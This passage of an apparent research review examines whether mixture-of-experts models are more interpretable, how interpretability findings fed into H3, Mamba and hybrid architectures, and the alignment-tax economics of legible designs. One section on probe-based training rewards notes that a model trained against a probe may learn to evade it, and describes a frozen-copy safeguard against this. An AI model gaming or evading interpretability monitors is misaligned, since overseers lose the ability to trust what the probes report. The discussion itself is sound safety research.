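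However, the test favours the experts. A dense model's probe has to distinguish the concept from everything else in the sample, but an expert's probe is tested only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron responds to all 2,500 examples of function calls and to 1,000 names in ordinary prose that are among the 2,500 other tokens. Its precision is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.83. If the router sends only code to the expert, the names drop out of the test and the same neuron's F1 rises to 1.0, although it's just as polysemantic. Filtering can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token as an example has an F1 of 0.95.

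The experts' scores are also selected from many more candidates. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each dense model and the best expert in any layer for each mixture of experts, so they chose from 32 candidates in OLMo-7B and 1,024 in OLMoE. Mixtral has 256 candidates and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so the number of candidates grows along with the sparsity that is supposed to explain the trend.

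Small samples make this worse. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of them, about 78, are used for testing. If 300 experts each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best score among them on 78 tokens would be about 98% by chance. The reported scores would be inflated in the same way if the researchers chose the best expert by its score on the test tokens, as their description suggests.

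The conclusion may still be right, but a fairer test would give the dense model's probes the same filtered tokens, choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would also check what else each neuron responds to, because a neuron that reliably responds to verbs may also respond to chess moves.

### Superposition in toy mixtures

Small artificial models avoid these problems because researchers know which features are present. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that models which skip unneeded neurons would benefit less from superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this by extending the earlier toy models. The networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

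The dense network represented more than one feature per dimension, which is called superposition. The mixtures of experts stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and got closer as the number of experts grew. Features can interfere with each other only if they are in the same expert.

The paper suggests that mixtures of experts can be easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance". But the dense network's loss was lower by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, however rarely the features occurred, because superposition let it store more of them. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison also put the mixtures at a disadvantage, because they had the same total number of parameters but used only a fifth to a quarter of their dimensions on each input. In a separate set of even smaller models, Chaudhari and colleagues instead kept the number of active parameters equal, and adding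 experts lowered the average loss. So the structure that reduced superposition raised the loss for a given amount of memory but lowered it for a given amount of computation.

Routing didn't guarantee clean features, though. In 100 models with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts didn't represent any feature free of superposition. When the researchers set up the router so that each expert started with its own group of features, the number fell to 335. In other experiments, experts tended to cleanly represent the most important of the features they started with, so what an expert learns depends partly on what the router sends it first.

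A mixture could avoid superposition completely with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 20 features and two present at a time, that takes 190 experts. With 100 features and five at a time, it takes about 75 million. Real text has far more features, so real experts each have to handle many combinations.

Chaudhari and colleagues also call features "monosemantic" if they don't overlap, even when they don't line up with single neurons, so the study doesn't show that the neurons themselves became readable.

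### One description per expert

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only certain tokens, one sentence might describe the whole expert. Describing experts instead of neurons would save a lot of work, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 6,144 experts but about 4.7 million neurons in them. For each of hundreds of experts, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a description based on the 20 passages where the expert had the strongest effect. A second model then used the description to separate ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test.

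Many of the descriptions are very specific. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Another completes role-playing game jargon, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with Iranian provinces and counties. Herbst and colleagues conclude that both sides of the old dispute were partly wrong, and that experts specialise in narrow tasks, some of which occur only within one subject.

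They also tested whether the experts affect predictions as their descriptions imply. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences that should activate the expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected from random selection.

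*RouterInterp* tests the same kind of description on a harder set of 15 passages where the router selects the expert and 85 where it doesn't. Always answering "selected" scores 0.67 on a balanced test but only 0.26 on this one. The scores below are averages over several layers.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
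| Description from the strongest effects, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp*'s description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

About a fifth of the earlier method's descriptions of OLMoE experts scored zero because they were too narrow. If an expert handles many things, the passages where it has the strongest effect may show only one of them.

### Experts with unrelated jobs

*RouterInterp*'s own descriptions do better because they assume that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. The team calls this the superposed specialisation hypothesis, and it resembles superposition in neurons.

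To test the hypothesis, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and estimated how much each feature helped an expert get selected. For every expert they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equally large, they would fall into

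$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts therefore seem to be more coherent than a random collection, but much less so than a single topic would make them.

Both reference points are debatable. A medical expert could reasonably have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital records, so one cluster is a very strict standard. The figure for chance is too high if the clusters differ in size. In the extreme case that one cluster held half of all the features, random selection would give about 10 clusters, and the experts would look no more coherent than chance.

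Individual examples make the hypothesis easier to believe. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to things that no ordinary topic would group together: words for bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

One of the two reasons the researchers give for why a router might group such unlike things is that it reduces interference. Text about bruises rarely mentions diodes, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusing them, whereas bruises and blisters often appear together and would interfere more if they shared neurons.

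Load balancing could have the same effect. EMO's developers found that a load-balancing penalty calculated on small batches pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. This explanation is weaker if the penalty is calculated over more text. OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough for thousands of documents, though the penalty may cover only part of a batch at a time. *RouterInterp* didn't test either explanation by training models with different penalties.

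Their descriptions are also far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, a typical description matches about 10 of the 15 passages where the router selects the expert, and about 11 of the 85 where it doesn't. A simple classifier that used the autoencoder's features directly, instead of a written description, predicted token-by-token selection with an F1 of 0.73 in one layer. Routing therefore follows features that researchers can detect, but the descriptions lose some of that information. Covering more features makes a description more accurate but longer, and so harder for a person to use.

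### Which expert writes each feature

Zhuo and colleagues studied what experts produce instead of when the router selects them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the combined output of all the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and repeated this for three layers. Because that output is a weighted sum, the strength of an active feature splits exactly into contributions from the individual experts:

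$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j \,(w_i \cdot u_j).$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is the share the router gives that expert, $w_i$ is the direction that detects feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. If three experts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a feature, they account for 60%, 30% and 10% of it.

Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominating a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the feature's total contributions over a large body of text. With 128 experts, an equal share would be 0.8%. Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of the features had one or two dominant experts, and over half had exactly one. The router's preference for some experts doesn't fully explain this. In the middle layer, the expert with the largest router share got 23% on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51%. Different experts also mostly dominated different features.

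Many of these experts have a recognisable subject. In one, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of features from the other experts. Others specialised in web pages, geometry, or arithmetic and polynomials. Of the 128 experts in the middle layer, 28 dealt mainly with computing and 20 with mathematics and reasoning. Another 21 dealt mainly with the form of the text, such as punctuation and formatting, which a list of ordinary subjects would have missed.

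This seems to contradict *RouterInterp*, but some of the labels support it. One expert is labeled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and another "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The labeling method may also hide other mixed experts. Zhuo and colleagues limited each label to nine words and told the language model that wrote them to drop lighter themes that didn't fit, so an expert with one large theme and ten small ones would look like a specialist.

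The two studies have no model in common either. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts can be narrower. The autoencoder also failed to explain 25% of the variation in the middle layer's output, so the labels can't cover that part.

### Neurons that matter for a subject

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, first looked for the neurons that matter for each kind of text, regardless of which expert they belong to. They ranked neurons by how much each one affects the layer's output, which depends on the neuron's activity, its outgoing weights and the share the router assigns to its expert. They did this for six models and nine groups of text, covering conversation, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese.

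Among the top 6.25% of neurons for each sample, two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74%. Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. The models therefore have neurons that matter mainly for certain kinds of text. Format mattered as well as subject, since multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

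These neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contain other neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that 13% to 23% of experts held more than their expected share of the neurons selected for only one group, and that together these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. These experts also received more tokens from the matching kind of text. This helps explain the old dispute, since an expert can favour medicine and still be used heavily for other subjects.

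The researchers also tested the neurons' importance by removing half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons and giving the model a programming test. It scored 4.0 when they had chosen which neurons to keep using all kinds of text, and 66.8 when they had used only tasks that require written answers, including code. The choice of neurons therefore matters a great deal for particular abilities. But knowing that a neuron matters for code doesn't tell us what it computes, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare their models with dense ones, which may have similar groups of neurons.

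### How the findings fit together

Most of these results can be true at the same time. Suppose an expert has separate neurons for bruises, diodes and the ends of brand names. Probes would show that each concept has its own neuron, and a study of outputs would show that this expert supplies most of the feature for bruises. But an explanation of what the expert is for, or why the router selected it, would be a list of unrelated things. The neurons in this example are legible, but the router's decisions are legible only with a long description.

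The evidence is stronger for some of the three levels than for others. There is fairly good evidence that routing decisions combine many features, because single descriptions predict them poorly and lists of features predict them better. Experts also clearly contribute to mostly different features, at least in the one model Zhuo and colleagues measured. The claim that neurons are cleaner in experts than in dense models rests on toy models and on the probes, which give experts a built-in advantage.

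More experts might make routing easier to read. *RouterInterp* cites work in which experts became increasingly monosemantic as their number grew very large. But it adds that such designs use more experts than is best for a given amount of compute, so beyond some point a developer would have to give up some compute efficiency to make the model more legible.

### What finished models can't show about cause

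Inspecting finished models can't establish that sparse routing made them more legible. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B differ in sparsity, but also in training data, size, depth and expert width. Even OLMoE and OLMo-7B, which come from the same family, have different numbers of layers. Matched pairs, such as the dense and standard models that EMO's developers trained, would be better subjects.

Even a matched pair wouldn't show that legible experts help a model learn, because sparse routing could save compute and separate features as two independent effects. The routers in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE group unrelated things, so a mixture of experts can evidently work well without experts that correspond to topics. EMO comes closer to testing whether legible experts help, because it made experts specialise by subject without changing the number of active experts. It learned slightly more slowly than the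 standard model.

Looking at models during training could help establish the order of events. Zhou and colleagues found that the neuron sets for different kinds of text were already distinct after 20 billion tokens. The ranking of experts by importance then changed little from one checkpoint to the next, while the neurons inside them kept reorganising. In OLMoE, neuron importance at the first checkpoint of the main training run had a correlation of only 0.34 with neuron importance at the last. An expert can therefore keep receiving similar tokens but process them differently, and a description based on the router alone would miss this change. To find out whether clearer specialisation speeds up learning, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it in otherwise identical runs and compare how quickly the loss falls.

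## The record of interpretability findings feeding into capabilities

Legibility could also speed up learning indirectly. What people learn from reading one model may help them design or train the next one, even if the next one is no easier to read. Some safety researchers worry that interpretability research, the study of how trained models work inside, already has this effect. Their best-known example is H3, a language-model architecture from 2022.

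### A test taken from induction heads

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes the word that followed it, "Lovelace", more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads account for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input.

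Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to find out why state space models, an alternative to attention, did well on audio but badly on language. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. A state space model instead carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, and updates it with each token.

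Fu and colleagues gave small two-layer models two tests. In the induction test, a special token appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". Guessing scores 5% on the first test and 25% on the second.

They also trained larger models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space designs.

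| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

From the failures on the puzzles, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to have both. Like attention, it computes a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each token, and it then combines them as

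$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The inner state space model, $\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}$, remembers the last few tokens, and the outer one, $\text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}$, can store something for the rest of the text. When the "2" in the example arrives, the inner multiplication lets it into long-term storage because the token before it was "a". When "a" comes up again, the outer multiplication releases the "2".

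The models in the perplexity columns all had about 125 million parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens, so they make a fairly good matched comparison. If loss again falls as compute to the power −0.06, Gated State Spaces had a compute ratio to the Transformer of about 2.3 and H3 had one of about 1.1. H3 with two attention layers had a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{\ln 19.6}{\ln 20.6}\right)^{1/0.06} \approx 0.76.$$

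These ratios are rough because the exponent comes from other models. A larger, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

Fu and colleagues credited Olsson's team with the argument that these abilities matter for in-context learning. They credited the multiplications to linear attention, an older simplification of attention, and the recall test to a 2016 paper on a different kind of memory. The faster algorithm they developed for running such layers on existing chips had nothing to do with interpretability.

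The follow-up, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), used similar puzzles, which it called "mechanistic design" benchmarks. It tested two-layer models because that was the usual depth in research on circuits. It found that designs with better recall also tended to have a lower loss on ordinary text, so an experiment on a tiny model might predict how a large one would perform. A single Hyena layer could solve the recall test, but the paper left working out how to future research, so an interpretability finding had helped produce a layer that its designers did not fully understand.

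### From H3 to Mamba

The state space models inside H3 update their state in the same way whatever the current token is. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used two tasks to show why this is a problem. One was the induction test. The other was selective copying, which requires a model to memorise a few coloured tokens scattered at random among blanks that a fixed update can't skip.

Mamba makes the update depend on the token. In the simplest case the state $h$ is a single number, and the update is

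$$h_t = e^{-\Delta}\,h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta})\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and the model computes $\Delta$ from it. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 at a blank, the state keeps 99% of its old value. If $\Delta$ is 5 at a coloured token, the new input replaces more than 99% of it. A real layer has many such numbers and can therefore store several tokens.

Gu and Dao built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's design with the fully connected layers of a Transformer. They reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. Mamba also solved the induction test on sequences of over a million tokens. That result overstates Mamba's memory, because the test requires remembering only one token. Mamba's state has a fixed size, so it can't store an arbitrarily long passage word for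 word.

### Similar layers in current models

Because of this limit, developers now usually combine such layers with some attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with a few attention layers. The largest, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA kept this combination in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, and has announced a new architecture for Nemotron 4, due in early 2027.

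The Chinese developers of Qwen and Kimi use a related layer, Gated DeltaNet. The paper that introduced it is subtitled "Improving mamba2 with delta rule", according to the reference list of *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). The delta rule corrects the memory instead of just adding to it. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5. Plain linear attention adds 5, so the memory returns 8. The delta rule, at full strength, adds only the difference of 2, so the memory returns 5.

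Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi, uses a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention, which can forget different parts of its memory at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the model essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. Its developer, Moonshot, says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as before (*Kimi K3开放日*, "Kimi K3 open day", a statement on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). But Moonshot attributes this gain to several innovations together, so the figure doesn't show how much came from the new layers.

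*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Qwen's developers trained three mixture-of-experts models, each with 25 billion parameters, on the same 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet raised the average to 53.8, with gains on eight of the nine. When those layers instead used attention limited to the last 128 tokens, the average was 51.2. A simple change that does not derive from H3 or Mamba therefore produced a third of the improvement.

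The finished model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached broadly similar scores to its predecessor with about a ninth of the training compute. Gated DeltaNet can't explain that reduction, because the predecessor already used it.

Developers mainly adopted these layers to process long texts faster and with less memory. A Nemotron model's Mamba layers need the same amount of memory after 100,000 tokens as after 100, while attention stores something for every token. For short texts the advantage is small or absent. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention became faster than ordinary attention only at about 8,000 tokens.

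In 2023, some safety researchers forecast that H3 was unlikely to become state of the art. It didn't, but its relatives now make up most of the sequence-processing layers in several leading open models. In Qwen3.5, three quarters of these layers are Gated DeltaNet. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing them raises perplexity more than 35,000-fold, compared with about 82-fold for removing the attention layers. The comparison is a little unfair because there are three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders can't check whether those models use similar layers.

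These layers have not made the models more legible. An attention head's scores show which earlier tokens it draws on, but a recurrent state mixes everything it has kept. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba builds up its ability to continue a repeated pattern gradually, over a longer context, instead of copying a token directly as Transformers can. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes a peculiarity of hybrids, spikes of extremely large activations just before the attention layers. Researchers therefore need to recheck on these models much of what they had learned about ordinary Transformers.

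### How much credit interpretability deserves

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that H3 was only weak evidence that interpretability advances capabilities. Earlier papers had also credited interpretability with improvements, but as far as Chan knew, none of those improvements had reached state-of-the-art models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability advances capabilities, but still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because testing models on toy tasks was an old idea and Gu and Dao had not used the specific measurements of induction from Olsson's team.

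The history supports Chan on the toy tasks. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on associative recall back to 1969, and by 2014 researchers were testing neural networks on a task much like the one Fu and colleagues used. The delta rule also has roots in older work outside interpretability, on linear attention and fast-changing weights.

H3's own results also suggest this. Gated State Spaces did little better than guessing on the induction test, but with two attention layers it reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as H3's 19.6 (compute ratios of about 0.80 and 0.76). The layer designed around the puzzles made a large difference on its own but only a small one once the model included attention, as nearly all large models now do. This is one comparison between small models, though, and the gap could be wider in larger models or on longer texts.

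Still, interpretability did contribute something, probably by helping people choose the right test sooner. A designer could try countless puzzles, and Olsson and colleagues had given a reason to think that induction mattered for language. S4D's 86% on the older recall test might have looked nearly good enough, while its 36% on the induction test was clearly a failure. The time saved is unclear and could be anything from a few weeks to a year or more.

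Other participants in the 2023 debate thought the small number of successes so far was irrelevant. They argued that engineers in other fields rely on tools that show what a system is doing, and that anyone who understood a neural network well could presumably improve it. Interpretability is supposed to help people build more reliable systems eventually, so they thought it would be strange if it never made systems more capable. Some added that many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so general insights are likely to be applied to capabilities first. One sceptic asked in reply for a single state-of-the-art advance in which interpretability had been decisive. H3's descendants are a better example now than they were in 2023, but calling interpretability decisive in their development would still overstate its role.

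### Using a model's internals to train it

By 2026 some researchers were applying interpretability directly to training. The most detailed published case comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. The usual way to reward accuracy is to have a stronger model check each claim with web searches, which is expensive.

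Prasad and colleagues instead used probes on the model's activations. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. More probes score the response, and reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher. The researchers trained the probes on judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search.

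The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections fixing errors. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so more than half of the total reduction required no change to the model's weights.

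The cost savings are clearer. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the Gemini judgments needed to train the probes. It also covers only the price of each reward, so it doesn't show that the model learned from fewer examples.

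Training left the model about as legible as before. The monitoring probes still worked. When they flagged a claim in the trained model's text as false, they were right at least 85% of the time, though they missed about four in ten false claims. A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, and *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a critical post, warns that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward merely by changing its own activations. They acknowledge that longer training might still defeat the method.

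In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire predicts "sample-efficient learning from natural language feedback". Its example is a model that trains on mathematics problems solved in pirate slang and so learns both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire wants to break each training update into parts that people can name, so that they can keep the mathematics and discard the slang. Deleting the "pirate" direction fails because the model learns to represent the slang in another way. Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem but so far work only for fairly simple behaviours.

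If such methods worked generally, they would lower the data ratio without restricting the architecture. Goodfire already promises models that "generalize from less data" in *Build AI models the way you write software*, the page for its product Silico, and says there that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". Silico costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and custom projects can cost millions.

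There is little published evidence for the claim about data. Goodfire's *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI* lists two other results. A model that proposes new materials produced about 30% more viable candidates after Goodfire gave it feedback from its own internals. Probes also detected when a reasoning model had already settled on an answer, which saved up to 68% of the tokens it would have written. Saving tokens reduces the compute needed to run the model but doesn't affect how fast it learns. The materials result may be a real gain in capability, but it doesn't compare how much data each method needs. Goodfire did not set out to make the model itself more legible in either case.

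### Limits of the case evidence

The record contains very few cases, and the main ones are not independent. Tri Dao worked on both H3 and Mamba, and Hyena built on H3, so the three architectures are closer to one case than to three. The other cases come from one company with a commercial interest in showing that interpretability improves models.

Most of what is known about influence also comes from the researchers themselves. The work may not have followed the tidy path from idea to design that a paper's introduction presents. Fu and colleagues might have tried several layers before finding that induction heads explained why one of them worked, or the puzzles might have guided every decision, and the citations would be the same in both cases. Researchers can also forget that an idea came from interpretability, which then gets too little credit.

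Unpublished work could bias the record in both directions. Companies that train the largest models have their own interpretability teams and good reasons to keep useful techniques secret, and Goodfire's customers may also keep theirs secret. But researchers seldom publish failed attempts to improve a model by studying its internals, so the share of findings that improve models may be even smaller than it appears.

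All these findings came from studying ordinary networks, which are hard to interpret. A model built to be legible might yield useful discoveries more often, because its circuits are easier to find, but some might apply only to similar models. Nobody has yet reported using a circuit found in a weight-sparse model, or a concept found in a model like Steerling-8B, to make an ordinary model learn faster.

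## What faster or slower learning would mean for safety incentives

A legible design that learns quickly would spread easily, but it would also speed up AI in general. Which effect matters more for safety depends partly on the cost ratio.

### Differential progress and the alignment tax

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that nobody can permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to work everywhere, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, this means promoting vaccines and delaying biological weapons. An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally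 is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators. The paper distinguishes several ways to reduce the risk from a technology. A safety technology modifies a dangerous technology, a defensive technology protects people without modifying it, and a substitute offers similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. A legible model that replaced an equally capable opaque one would be a substitute.

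Nielsen (2024) objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that it is often unclear which technologies belong on the list. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list included superintelligence, partly because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. A legible model that learns faster than ordinary ones is similarly hard to classify, because it is both easier to check and more powerful for the money.

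The second idea is the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system that reliably tries to do what people want, compared with one that doesn't. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *alignment tax*, Christiano thinks people can either find ways to pay the tax, for example by persuading or coordinating companies, or do research that lowers it.

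The cost ratio measures only part of this tax. A legible model can still have bad aims, though they are easier to find. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates the tax into three kinds. A performance tax makes the finished model worse, or makes it need more compute to do equally well. A development tax is the extra money and labour to build it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Most cost ratios measured so far concern training compute, which is part of the development tax.

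### Three prices for a billion-dollar run

Suppose a company plans a training run that would cost $1 billion with an ordinary design, and that compute is the only expense. The table shows what happens with a legible design at three compute ratios. The last column assumes that the whole industry adopts the design and that the compute in the largest runs otherwise grows fourfold a year. A ratio of $r$ then delays each level of performance by $\ln r / \ln 4$ years.

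| Cost ratio | Cost of an equally good legible model | Ordinary run that a $1 billion legible run would match | Change in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 billion | $10 million | 3.3 years later |
| 1.05 | $1.05 billion | $950 million | 13 days later |
| 0.8 | $800 million | $1.25 billion | 2 months earlier |

At a ratio of 100, the low end of what Gao and colleagues estimate for their weight-sparse models, no company would choose the legible design for its main product, because a competitor could match that product with a hundredth of the budget.

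The design could still be useful for research. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research and so don't have to compete for customers. If that work would normally take 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. Leike thinks that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases. The same reasoning applies to a legible model built for study. If an ordinary model of moderate ability costs $1 million to train, a legible equivalent costs $100 million, a tenth of the budget for the main run. Gao and colleagues hope to use their sparse models in a similar way.

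Some people hope that such ratios will fall as the price of solar power did. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* points out that solar and wind power were once expensive luxuries but are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions, thanks to research, policy support and growing scale. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time cumulative shipments doubled. At that rate, a ratio of 100 would take about 20 doublings to reach 1.05, or a millionfold increase in use. A ratio of 2.5, the rough estimate for Guide Labs' concept layer in small diffusion models, would take only four. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate for neural networks, and ordinary networks keep getting cheaper too. But the calculation shows why a design that almost nobody uses is unlikely to become competitive through use alone.

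At a ratio of 1.05, the legible model costs an extra $50 million, and several things could repay that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. If the company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, $100 million in sales to such customers would cover the cost. (They would have to accept the explanation, though, and a list of unnamed concepts might not satisfy a bank's regulator.)

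Easier debugging could also cover the extra $50 million cost of a legible design. Suppose an ordinary run has a one in four chance of a hidden fault that takes $200 million to repair, and a legible design lets engineers catch the fault early enough to avoid the repair. The expected saving is then $50 million.

OpenAI has accepted a similar expense before. Leike roughly estimates that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. InstructGPT was a much better product. Human raters preferred even its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Legibility would also have to bring a benefit of this kind, though a much smaller one would be enough.

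A small extra cost in training can also come with a larger extra cost in running the model. If the company spends $4 billion running the model over its lifetime, and the legible version also takes 5% more compute to run, that adds $200 million, four times the extra training cost. Leike warns that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models easily. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those two became more widely used, though Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways too.

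At a ratio of 0.8, the legible model costs $800 million instead of $1 billion, so every company has a reason to adopt it. But companies that compete on capability will probably spend the full $1 billion anyway and get a model that would otherwise have cost $1.25 billion. The whole industry would then reach each level of performance about two months sooner.

Faster-learning legible models make the world safer only if their legibility helps safety researchers enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose the industry would otherwise build a dangerously capable model in 36 months, and the new design shortens that to 34. Researchers would then have to be 6% more productive to get the same amount of work done, and legible models might easily make them so. With a ratio of 0.1, however, the model would arrive about 20 months early, so researchers would have only 16 months and would need to be about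 2.2 times as productive.

This calculation leaves out benefits other than research, such as catching faults in models already in use. It also assumes that everyone gets the design at once. If only one careful company had it, that company could spend the $200 million on safety testing without falling behind, similar to Bostrom's exception for responsible countries. Competition makes such spending harder once everyone has the design.

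### Keeping the speed and dropping the legibility

The example also assumes that companies must adopt a whole design, but the evidence on experts suggests that they often won't have to. EMO seems to have learned quickly because of expert sparsity, not the rule that made its experts specialise by subject, so a developer who wants fast learning can use the experts without the rule. This is an inference from how the models perform, since nobody has studied how companies would respond to a legible design that learns quickly.

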